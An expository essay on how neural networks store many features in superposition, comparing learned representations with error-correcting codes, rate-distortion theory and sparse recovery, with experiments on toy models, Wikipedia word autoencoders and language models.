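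Most of Prieto and colleagues' paper is about words that tend to occur together, but two experiments use inputs without such correlations. In one, a small network received pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States and had to classify the direction from one to the other, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Subtracting the cities' coordinates solves this task, but the network never received them. Prieto and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict coordinates from the learned vectors of some cities, then tested it on the others. Its predictions explained 98% of the variance in the held-out cities' coordinates.

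The other network learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on this task represent each number by sines and cosines of angles, so the numbers lie on circles.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the networks rely on these values by removing either the dimensions that carry them or the remaining dimensions, which made up more than 90% of the total.

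| | Map directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9% correct | 100% correct |
| Only the value dimensions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value dimensions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

An accuracy of 22% is about what guessing would achieve with four directions to choose from. The remaining dimensions still contribute something, since the map network's loss rose about fivefold without them. The results show that a network can learn to compute with graded values when this helps with the task. But we can't infer from them how common value-coding features are in language models, because both tasks have an obvious solution in terms of coordinates or angles.

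The network has little need to round these values to the nearest allowed value. A small error in Denver's coordinates gives a position just outside Denver, and Seattle is still to the north-west. The error changes the direction only when two cities have nearly the same latitude or longitude. A code designer would try to put Denver's codeword far from those of its neighbours, but the map network does better to keep them close, because it can then subtract positions to find the direction between cities.

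A language model provides a less artificial case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, which would suggest a value-coding feature along a single direction.

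Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Ten learned features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the positions in between. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model's line-break predictions changed to match, so the model does use this representation. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a network stores a number along a straight line.

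The model represents character counts along a curve, where 42 is close to 43 and far from 90. Because counts are whole numbers, it could have used a codebook of 150 well-separated codewords instead. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between giving every count its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and using a single dimension, which wouldn't keep the counts distinct enough. Probes trained to identify the exact count after the first layer are typically off by about five characters. The model still predicts line breaks well, so this imprecision in its early layers is apparently tolerable.

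### Errors that land nearby

Mistaking a line's length of 42 characters for 43 matters only if the next word just barely fits, but mistaking it for 120 could cause a line break while the line is still half empty. Coding theory usually treats all wrong messages as equally bad.

Suppose a sender transmits a number from 0 to 7 using seven bits, with a code in which any two of the eight codewords differ in four positions. This code corrects any single flip, but three flips usually bring the received string closer to a wrong codeword. If the sender assigned the codewords to numbers at random, decoding to a wrong codeword gives a number that is off by 3 on average.

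Alternatively, the sender can write the number as a row of ones followed by zeros, with 1110000 for 3, and the receiver can count the ones. This code corrects no errors, so a single flip always changes the number by 1, but three flips change it by only 1 or 3. Which code is better depends on how noisy the channel is and how much worse a large mistake is than a small one.

Curto and colleagues compared codes like these with random codes in simulations of neurons that each respond to a range of stimuli, such as a range of angles or a patch of floor. Each code had 75 on-off neurons, and noise flipped some of them at random. The random codes had the same number of codewords and about the same share of active neurons, but they assigned random patterns to stimuli. For every code, a decoder picked the most likely codeword.

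The receptive-field codes recovered the exact stimulus less than 80% of the time at every noise level tested, while the random codes were nearly perfect when there were few false activations. In a receptive-field code, a small change in the stimulus usually switches just one neuron on or off, so a codeword typically differs from its nearest neighbour in a single position, and the code's minimum distance is 1 however redundant it is.

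For angles, the receptive-field codes matched the random codes when answers within 5% of the range were accepted, and in some cases did slightly better. For orientations between 0 and 180 degrees, 5% is 9 degrees, and the cited experiments on people found errors of about 4 to 12 degrees. The receptive-field codes also tend to give similar stimuli similar codewords. In one example with positions on a floor, the distance between two stimuli had a correlation of 0.46 with the number of neurons that differed between their codewords. For the two kinds of random code, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.02.

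This comparison may overstate how well the random codes perform, because a more biologically realistic decoder might do much worse on them, as Curto and colleagues note. But the simulations use idealized neurons whose responses the researchers chose, so they can't show that brains or trained networks tend to use codes like those neurons produce.

The trained networks discussed so far fit the idea that the code depends on how much each error matters. The image classifiers whose classes ended up equally far apart were trained with a loss that treats all wrong classes alike. In the map network, a small error in a city's position rarely changes the answer, and nearby cities have similar coordinates. Language models probably contain both kinds of case. If a layer confuses Paris with Lyon, many of the model's predictions about the following text barely change, so there is little pressure to keep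 the two far apart. The pressure is much stronger where the text depends on which city it is.

### Rate-distortion theory

Information theory also has tools for graded messages. In the last part of his 1948 paper, Shannon observes that specifying a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many bits, so a noisy channel of finite capacity cannot transmit it exactly. He therefore considers how many bits it takes to specify the quantity within a given tolerance.

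Shannon introduces a distance ρ(x, y) that measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the message was x. It can be the squared error, or for speech it can be the share of words that listeners misunderstand. The usual coding problem is the special case in which ρ counts the wrong symbols. Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of this work, asks for the smallest number of bits per message that keeps the average distance below a limit D. For a number with a Gaussian distribution of variance σ² and squared error as the distance, the answer is

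$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

for D up to σ². Halving the typical error always costs one more bit. There is no point at which the value suddenly becomes exact, and a channel of capacity C can deliver the required accuracy only if R(D) is at most C.

The formula allows a rough comparison of the two tasks. For 25 active features out of 10,000, naming the active ones takes about 250 bits if all combinations are equally likely. Describing their values to within a tenth of their standard deviation takes at most about 3.3 bits each, or 83 bits for all 25, because a Gaussian needs the most bits of any distribution with the same variance. At this precision, most of the information is therefore discrete. Ten times more precision would add another 83 bits.

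Rate-distortion theory also predicts uneven accuracy. Take two independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.25, and suppose two bits are available per pair. If each number gets one bit, the squared errors add up to about 0.27. If the first gets both bits and the receiver always assumes the average for the second, they add up to 0.125, which is the lowest possible total. The second number gets no bits until the squared error in the first has fallen to 0.0625, the variance of the second. This resembles how toy networks represent important features and drop the others. A designer who counts wrong messages, by contrast, has no reason to leave any message out.

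Like Shannon's capacity, the formula does not give the number of features that fit into a layer with almost no noise. The prediction about how to divide limited accuracy seems more likely to carry over, because it follows from which errors the loss penalizes most.

### Analog coding

Rate-distortion theory doesn't by itself favour codes that keep similar messages close together. In Shannon's proof, the sender rounds a long stretch of messages to one entry in a list, then transmits that entry's number with an ordinary error-correcting code. A layer has to encode each token's features as they arise, so it can't wait to combine them with features from many later tokens. Analog coding skips the conversion to bits and turns the value directly into a signal that varies with it.

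The simplest analog code is optimal when a sender transmits a Gaussian number once over a channel with Gaussian noise. Suppose the signal has 15 times the power of the noise. The capacity is then two bits, so no scheme can get the typical error below a quarter of the number's standard deviation. The sender can reach this limit by scaling the number to the permitted power, and the receiver by multiplying what arrives by a constant. The decoder is therefore a linear readout, with no codebook and no rounding to the nearest codeword.

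The simple method falls short of the limit when there are more dimensions than numbers. With three transmissions per number, the lowest achievable typical error drops to 1/64 of the standard deviation, but sending the same value three times and averaging reduces the error only to about 1/7. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) explains geometrically how to do better. The possible values form a line, which the sender can lengthen by bending it back and forth through the available space. The same noise then covers a smaller fraction of the line, so the receiver can recover the value more accurately.

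Bending the line brings distant parts of it close together. If the noise is large enough to bridge the gap between them, the receiver may pick the wrong stretch and get a very different value. Shannon concludes that any system that makes full use of extra dimensions has such a noise threshold. The sharp drop in the performance of digital codes has a similar cause.

Claude's representation of character counts resembles a mild version of this. The twisting curve is longer than a straight line would be, which helps separate nearby counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a probe for one count also responds faintly to counts some distance away on either side, which they identify as interference. A large enough error could in principle turn one count into a very different one, although ordinary errors seem to shift the count only slightly.

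Superposition usually has the opposite problem, with more values than dimensions. Shannon also shows how to pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.39 and 0.99 become 0.3999. This is as fragile as storing features in the binary digits of one activation. An error of 0.0001 can change 0.3999 to 0.4000, which unpacks to 0.40 and 0.00. A safer way to save dimensions is to use the fact that many messages rarely or never occur. In Shannon's example of television, successive frames are nearly identical, so the pictures that actually occur take up far fewer dimensions than the number of picture elements suggests.

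## Features that occur together

Engineers normally remove predictable patterns from messages first (source coding) and then add redundancy suited to the channel's noise (channel coding). Shannon's theorems imply that separating the two steps loses no efficiency if the sender can encode very long blocks at once. The separation also makes error-correcting codes easier to design, because the designer can treat all messages as equally likely and doesn't need to know whether the bits come from a film or a phone call.

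Suppose a source produces two bits that are always equal. Source coding replaces 00 with 0 and 11 with 1, and the three-bit repetition code can then protect the remaining bit. A sender who skips both steps still gets some protection, since a receiver who sees 01 knows there was an error. Shannon points out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that telegraphy benefits from this redundancy. Proper encoding of English could save about half the time on a noiseless line, but uncompressed text lets a reader correct many wrong letters from context.

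A layer of a network doesn't have two steps. A single set of directions turns feature values into activations, so those directions have to exploit the regularities among the features and also limit interference. For a linear readout, Shi and colleagues give a formula in which the two tasks meet. Let M be the matrix of all products $b_i \cdot w_j$ between readouts and directions, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Without noise, and with feature values that average zero, the expected squared error over all features is

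$$\operatorname{tr}\left((M-I)\,\Sigma\,(M-I)^\top\right)$$

The off-diagonal entries of M − I are the interference between pairs of features, and Σ determines whether their contributions tend to cancel or add up. If m features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and all have variance σ², the error is at least $(m-d)\sigma^2$ for any choice of directions and readouts. For three features in two dimensions, that minimum is the variance of one feature. The error can be lower when the features are correlated.

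### Two features that always agree

In the earlier example, two independent yes-or-no features in one dimension pointed in opposite directions, and a ReLU recovered both unless they were present together. The same arrangement would be useless for two features that always have the same value, because h would always be zero.

These features should share a direction instead. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, h is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and both readouts give

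$$w_i h = \tfrac{1}{2} f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_2$$

If both features have the value 1, both readings are 1. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature. This constructive interference helps to reconstruct a feature because the features that interfere with it tend to occur with it.

The two codewords are identical, so the code's minimum distance is zero and no decoder can tell the features apart. The arrangement works only because no input requires the decoder to do so. If feature 1 appears alone, both readings are 0.5, which is too low for feature 1 and should be zero for feature 2. A better decoder could work out from h that exactly one feature is present, but not which one.

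Sharing a direction can work better than using opposite directions even if the two features sometimes occur separately. Among inputs that contain at least one of the two, let r be the fraction that contain both. A shared direction causes a squared error of 0.5 when only one feature is present, so the average error is (1 − r)/2. Opposite directions with a ReLU cause a squared error of 2 when both are present, so the average error is 2r. Sharing is therefore better when r exceeds 20%. For two independent features that each occur on 1% of inputs, r is only about 0.5%, so opposite directions are far better.

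### How interference completes a reading

Prieto and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of features. They start from a linear autoencoder, which compresses the feature list f with W and rebuilds it with the same directions and no ReLU. In the best solution, the matrix $P = W^\top W$ projects the list onto its first d principal components, the perpendicular directions along which feature lists vary most. A constant offset takes care of the averages, so $f_i$ here means a feature's difference from its average. The reconstruction of feature i is

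$$\hat f_i = P_{ii} f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} f_j$$

The rank of the covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the lists vary at all. If the rank is no greater than d, the projection discards nothing, so $\hat f_i$ equals $f_i$. Subtracting the feature's own contribution from both sides leaves the interference:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} f_j = (1 - P_{ii})\, f_i$$

The interference therefore contributes exactly the part of the reading that the feature's own signal does not. In the two-feature example, every entry of P is 1/2, so the signal and the interference each contribute half.

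$P_{ii}$ is also the leverage of feature i, its share of the available dimensions, which averages d/m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average feature would supply only a tenth of its own reading, and other features would supply the rest. Low leverage made features hard to read in the earlier analysis because all the other features could vary independently. Here they can't, so low leverage does no harm.

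Real data rarely fit the condition exactly. More often, a few components account for most of the variance and the rest account for a little each. The projection then misses some part $\varepsilon_i$ of each feature, and the interference becomes $(1 - P_{ii}) f_i - \varepsilon_i$, which is mostly helpful but includes some error. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove the small false readings this error causes, so a network can use constructive interference while filtering out harmful interference.

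A network with a ReLU could keep its features apart, as in the standard toy model, instead of using constructive interference. But that takes directions of length about 1, whose squared lengths add up to roughly m, while those of the projection add up to only d. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it pushes the network towards constructive interference. The reduction in the sum is largest when m is much greater than d.

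Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle, as those of the months might. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear one did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

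### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Artificial features have whatever correlations the researchers choose. To get more natural correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these yes-or-no lists. The features are known exactly in this setup, unlike in a language model, and their correlations come from real text.

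January appears in the same block as February or December more often than it appears with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main components. Words like "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they often occur with. "December" therefore adds to the reading for "Christmas", but if all twelve months appear in a block, their contributions nearly cancel and don't produce a false reading.

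Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder can recover the overlapping features to a chosen accuracy, and nonlinear when only a nonlinear decoder can. The months are in linear superposition because no two of their directions were perpendicular, yet a newly fitted linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

That result alone doesn't show that the interference was constructive. A linear decoder could have removed the interference between months instead of using it. Twelve overlapping directions can have twelve readouts that are each unaffected by the other eleven features, as in the earlier example of two directions with an overlap of 0.6.

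Comparing words alone with words in context gives better evidence. The autoencoder barely responded to "Beatles" and the band members' surnames on their own, yet it reconstructed them with an R² above 0.5 in real text. In 81% of the held-out samples containing "Beatles", the reconstruction was better than for the word by itself. If interference only did harm, the autoencoder would reconstruct a word best when no other word was present. Instead, related words raised the output for "Beatles", and when similar text didn't contain the word, the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept that output near zero.

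"Christmas" is frequent enough to get a longer direction, and its reading was about 0.2 when it appeared alone. Context such as "December" and "Day" also improved its reading in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every sample, and the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct the word without related terms such as "barometric". Real blocks contain many words, so a block with only one is very unusual, and these comparisons may exaggerate how badly the autoencoder would do on a word in an ordinary but unrelated passage.

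With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5 for R², the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 presumably didn't reach the threshold with either decoder. Only a small share of the words were therefore in linear superposition, though frequent words make up a large share of any text. The counts don't measure how many words benefit from constructive interference, because a frequent word can be easy to read linearly if it has a dimension almost to itself, and "Beatles" benefits from its context while still relying on the ReLU.

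Related words had similar directions even when the autoencoder reconstructed them badly. In a network with only 200 dimensions, the words for sciences formed a cluster with separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could only partly recover many of these words. It had apparently learned that a word belonged to astronomy before it had room to represent which word it was. So finding related features close together doesn't show that a network represents any one of them accurately.

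These clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but weight decay made them distinct again. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months also became nearly perpendicular, while those for the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their order. Both results fit the theory, which predicts constructive interference when dimensions are scarce or weight decay penalizes large weights.

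Longer blocks of text put more words on each list. They also strengthened the shared structure, so fewer principal components explained 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. Longer lists should be harder to recover according to the formulas that depend on k, the number of active features. These results don't refute the formulas, because reproducing the autoencoder's output isn't the same as recovering the original words, but they suggest that k alone is a poor guide to difficulty when features are strongly correlated.

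Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and circles in a second text collection, OpenWebText, and in a small transformer that had to report which words had appeared so far. All of these networks had to reproduce their input, whereas a language model has to predict what comes next. Clusters of related features do occur in language models, and features occurring together is a plausible explanation, but other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, in the network that compared the positions of cities, the directions formed a map even though no pair of cities occurred together more often than any other.

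### Why the usual advice about distance fails

Large distances between codewords protect every message equally, which makes sense if all messages are about equally likely. When some messages are more likely than others, a receiver can make fewer errors by taking their probabilities into account.

In the three-bit repetition code, suppose the sender transmits 0 99% of the time and the line flips a tenth of the bits. The receiver gets 110. A majority vote gives 1, but the sender is 11 times more likely to have transmitted 000 with two bits flipped than 111 with one bit flipped. A receiver who always chooses the more probable explanation gets 0.4% of messages wrong, compared with 2.8% for the majority vote. For the rare message 1, however, the failure rate rises from 2.8% to 27%, because the receiver now reads only 111 as 1.

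Constructive interference involves a similar tradeoff. The presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas", and the overlap between their directions adds that evidence to the reading for "Christmas". The negative bias then raises the amount of evidence needed for the autoencoder to output "Christmas". This makes typical passages easier to reconstruct, but passages that mention Christmas in an unexpected place become harder.

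A telegraph reader can use knowledge of English to repair a misspelled word, but the codeword for each letter stays the same whatever the reader knows. In the autoencoder, training builds the statistics of which features occur together into the feature directions. Even a linear readout, which can't compute which combinations are likely, then benefits from those statistics. The drawback is that the directions always overlap, even when the features that usually occur with a given feature are absent or misleading.

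When features occur together, the codebook that minimizes average loss can have directions much closer together than random ones. Moving the directions for "December" and "Christmas" apart would reduce their interference but might make the reconstruction worse. So a measure like the Welch bound, which counts every overlap as harmful, can't show whether a network has arranged correlated features well.

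### Predicting which combinations fail

If overlapping directions cause errors on unusual combinations of concepts, the geometry of the individual concepts should predict which combinations a model gets wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such predictions without running the model on the combinations.

One of their tasks uses questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, here who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They then proceeded as follows:

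1. Record the residual stream at the last token of each single-step question.
2. Subtract the average activation for similar kinds of prompt, because differences between kinds of prompt would otherwise dominate the comparison.
3. Calculate how closely the resulting vectors $a_i$ line up. For n vectors, the score is

$$\max_i \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

With two vectors, this is half the size of their cosine similarity. A higher score should mean a higher risk of failure. Lu and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and on average equals the overall failure rate for a random one.

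| Model | Failure rate on two-step questions | Score of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The ranking was better than chance for all three models but far from precise. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between overlap and a correct answer was −0.21, so overlap accounts for only about 4% of the variation between individual questions. Without the second step of the procedure, the correlation was +0.18 and the ranking was slightly worse than chance. Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between groups of questions, which vary in both difficulty and typical overlap. Within each group, more overlap went with more errors even before the subtraction.

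A second task asked models for facts in ten languages. The researchers compared the activation for each fact in English with the directions that vary most in text from the target language. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking scored above the failure rate in every language, with the biggest gain in Dutch (0.419 compared with 0.219). For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model was trained on a lot of Chinese and can retrieve some facts without going through English.

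These results support the general idea that overlap makes concepts harder to combine. It is less clear whether the failures are a side effect of constructive interference. That explanation requires that the overlapping concepts usually occur together and that the failures happen on inputs that break this pattern. Lu and colleagues couldn't count how often concepts occurred together in the language models' training data, and their score ignores the sign of each overlap. The vectors are also whole activations, which may combine many features.

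They could count occurrences in SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Overlap predicted errors better than concept frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings. But commands whose concepts had occurred together more often were slightly more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unusual combinations caused the errors. The comparison didn't hold command length constant, though, so longer commands could explain this result.

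Another SCAN experiment compared 75 models trained on the same data and differing only in their random seed. If each model's failures depended mainly on its own accidental arrangement of directions, its own geometry should have predicted them much better than the other models' geometry did. On average, a model's own geometry ranked 42nd out of 75, counting from the worst predictor, compared with 38th by chance. This small difference is statistically significant, but most of the predictive information seems to be common to all the models, as expected if the data largely determine which concepts overlap.

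For OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy didn't rise steadily over roughly the first tenth of the ranking, where overlap is highest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these closely aligned concepts may interfere constructively. A more direct test would compare pairs with equal overlap but different rates of co-occurrence in the training text. If constructive interference explains this result, the model should do well on the pairs that usually occur together and badly on the others.

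### When separation returns

Elhage and colleagues had already trained toy models on correlated features, and those models mostly stored them with little overlap. With two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up perpendicular. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps, and therefore the interference, were between the sets. This is close to the opposite of what happened with the months in narrow autoencoders.

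The difference comes partly from the feature values. Features in a correlated set were always active at the same time, but each took its own random value between 0 and 1, so knowing one value didn't reveal the other. When the features are active, replacing two values with their average gives an expected squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one of them. Merging is a good compromise when only one dimension is available, but separate directions are better when there's room. The words in the Wikipedia experiment are either present or absent, and they have many correlated companions, so context can supply much more of what a short direction leaves out.

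When three correlated pairs of features had to share two dimensions, their arrangement depended on how often the features were active. Below about 5%, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As activity increased, the pairs merged one at a time, each into a single direction, and all three had merged at about 25%. Merging is a sensible solution for the network, but Shi and colleagues point out that a method that looks for a separate direction for every feature may count it as a failure.

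Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example. They overlap because their interference is harmless, not because they help each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, which arises because features rarely occur together, from structural interference, which arises because they are related. Both kinds produce overlap, so we can't tell them apart by the size of the overlap.

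The standard picture of well-separated directions therefore still applies in two situations. If features are sparse and only weakly correlated, interference contains almost no information about the feature being read, so the network can only keep interference small and filter out what remains. If a layer has nearly as many dimensions as features, it can give each feature its own direction and gains little from relying on context. In the Wikipedia experiment, frequent words were the first to get their own directions.

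Language models probably contain a mixture of features that interfere constructively and features stored well apart. Models seem to store many more features than they have dimensions, and developers commonly train them with weight decay, both of which favour constructive interference. But if few other features regularly occur with a rare name, its context helps little, and the model may need to keep the name well apart from similar ones. Predicting the proportions of the mixture would require the covariance of the model's features, and estimating that covariance requires a reliable list of the features.

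## Too many features: sudden failure or gradual loss

As a digital television signal weakens, the picture usually stays perfect until a small further drop makes it disappear. Engineers call this the cliff effect, and Shannon's theorem explains it. A long, well-designed code that sends two bits for every message bit works almost perfectly while the line flips fewer than about 11% of the bits, because the line's capacity is then above one half. Beyond that point the code fails. If networks stored features the way such a code stores messages, a layer could take on more features with hardly any errors until, at some number, it lost nearly all of them.

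A noisy channel doesn't by itself cause sudden failure, since a learned code can degrade gradually even when the noise is real. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (2018) points out that the usual digital design, with separate steps for compression and error correction, fails in a channel worse than the one it was built for and gains nothing from a better one. The networks in *Bandwidth-Agile Image Transmission with Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2020) were instead trained to turn images directly into signals and back, and image quality changed gradually with the noise.

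### The cliff in sparse recovery

A closer comparison for superposition is sparse recovery, where the message is a set of active features. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, add up k out of m random directions at equal strength, add Gaussian noise, and ask how many dimensions a decoder needs to work out which k they were. The answer is approximately

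$$d^* \approx \frac{\log_2 \binom{m}{k}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + S/N)}$$

This is the number of bits it takes to name the active set, divided by the channel's capacity per dimension. Naming a hundred active features out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, as before, and a signal with 15 times the power of the noise carries at most two bits per dimension, so d* is about 735. Slightly above the threshold, the best decoder finds almost all the active features. Slightly below it, no decoder finds even a small fixed fraction of them. (The proof covers very large m, k well below √m and a strong signal.)

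The jump is so extreme because 735 dimensions are only just enough. Each must provide its full two bits, which is possible only if the decoder can't predict any part of it from the earlier ones. If the decoder could recover half the active set from the first 400 dimensions, it could partly predict the 401st. That dimension would then provide less than two bits, and 735 would no longer be enough.

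Without noise this threshold disappears, because a single dimension can in principle hold the whole set. But practical decoders still fail suddenly. For *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), Donoho and Tanner ran millions of noise-free recovery problems with the standard method from compressed sensing. As k grew, success dropped from nearly certain to nearly impossible, at almost the same k for many kinds of random matrix. By their formula, a million features in 4,096 dimensions can have about 370 active at once before recovery fails. The drop gets steeper as the problem gets larger, and *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) found the same for other decoders.

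Graded values soften the failure only partly. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) describes a threshold above which the error stays proportional to the noise. Below it, the ratio of error to noise grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

### Storing more features

"Too many features" can mean that a layer stores more features, that one input activates more of them, or that the network must compute more new features from existing ones. Sparse recovery depends mostly on how many features are active, because the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number stored.

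In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied storage in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They kept 10,240 features, with one active on average, and varied the width from 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They also used weight decay to control how much superposition the network used. Ordinary weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to almost nothing, while a reversed version pushed all directions towards length one.

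With weight decay, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest. Its loss was close to a constant times the total frequency of the dropped features, so how the loss changed with width depended on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, the loss ideally falls with width $d$ as $d^{-0.2}$, and doubling the width lowers it by 13%.

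When the network stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the network's width. This held for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. The squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/d, so doubling the width halves the interference. If frequencies fall off very steeply, crowding among the rare features changes the exponent. Neither version had a width at which the loss suddenly jumped.

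Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models. They treated each token as a feature and the matrix that produces the output scores as the list of feature directions. The average squared overlap was again roughly 1/d. After they subtracted a constant for each dataset and model family, the remaining loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

This fits the toy model well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The wider models were deeper too, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to reduce the loss independently of width. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the output matrix don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

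A network may not store every feature if training doesn't fix the lengths of the feature directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model this way on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped others, although nothing distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the share of features stored rose, reaching 100% at a critical width. Beyond that width, the loss fell as 1/d.

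The critical width is the width at which dropping a feature would add as much loss as the interference from storing it. Only the interference shrinks as the layer gets wider, and the two balance at a width of order $k \log(m/k)$, or 265 in this case, ignoring a constant factor. Sparse recovery fails abruptly at a width given by the same expression, but Guo and colleagues found no jump. The share of features stored rose continuously to 100%, and the loss curve only bent.

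A likely reason is that the network can drop features. Storing fewer features means fewer are active at once, which reduces interference for the rest. Someone testing a sparse-recovery method, by contrast, keeps the list of features fixed.

Once every feature is stored, the theory predicts a total squared error per input proportional to

$$\frac{k^2}{d}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}$$

With 50 features active, increasing the number stored from 10,000 to 100,000 raises this by about 43%. With 10,000 stored, increasing the number active from 50 to 100 makes it about 3.5 times as large.

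### Activating more features at once

Interference on each reading has an average square proportional to k/d, and the ReLU needs a larger negative bias to remove the false readings it causes. That bias distorts the readings of the k active features, and the k resulting errors, each of size k/d, add up to a loss proportional to k². Below the critical width, where dropped features cause most of the loss, the loss grows only in proportion to k. Guo and colleagues confirmed both patterns in trained networks. Liu and colleagues saw roughly linear growth even with strong superposition, but they tested averages of only 1 to about 7.5 active features, and the k² formula assumes many.

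Either way the average error rises smoothly, and yet the same readings can also show a cliff if we score them differently. Take the earlier example of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, with a linear readout that reports every feature above 0.5. The same Gaussian estimate gives these rough figures for different numbers of active features:

| Active features | Absent features reported | Chance that the whole list is right |
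|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 50 | 3 | 5% |
| 100 | 700 | practically 0 |

The chance of getting the whole list of active features right drops sharply between 40 and 50 active features. But even with a hundred active, more than 99.9% of the individual readings are on the correct side of the threshold. Coding theory would normally count a list with any errors as a lost message, whereas a training loss adds up the individual errors.

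These results come from simulations and toy models. In a language model, it is hard to increase the number of active features without also changing which ones occur together. The longer passages in Prieto and colleagues' experiments changed both.

### Computing more functions

The clearest account of a network running out of room comes from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, a paper about how networks compute. It trains networks with one hidden layer on logical formulas such as "(x3 and x11) or (x9 and x13) or ...", where each bracket is a clause. A neuron can compute "x3 and x11" as ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), which is positive only if both variables are 1. The clause's code is the set of neurons that do this calculation. One neuron can help compute several clauses as long as no two codes share too many neurons.

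The signs of the weights reveal the codes. A neuron belongs to a clause's code if it has positive weights from all the clause's variables and a positive weight to the output. In the 16-neuron network mentioned earlier, the code for "x3 and x11" is neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and the code for "x9 and x13" is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. If x3 and x11 are both true, all six neurons of their code respond. The variables x3 and x4 belong to different clauses and share only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce a much weaker signal. Neuron 3, which has a negative weight to the output, offsets that signal.

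The pattern is visible by eye, and a simple program could also detect it. For formulas with two variables per clause, the program looked for the pairs of variables whose first-layer weights were most similar in size. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula, the program almost always recovered every clause.

To overload the networks, the researchers used formulas with 32 variables and four variables per clause, and raised the number of clauses from 2 to 64. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began to build up once there were about as many clauses as neurons. A rough count explains why:

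1. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those neurons are positive. (If all were positive, a neuron couldn't distinguish four true variables in one clause from four in different clauses.)
2. With j neurons and ℓ variables, that leaves about jℓ/4 positive weights for building codes.
3. Each neuron in a clause's code uses four of them, so c clauses can have about jℓ/(16c) code neurons each.

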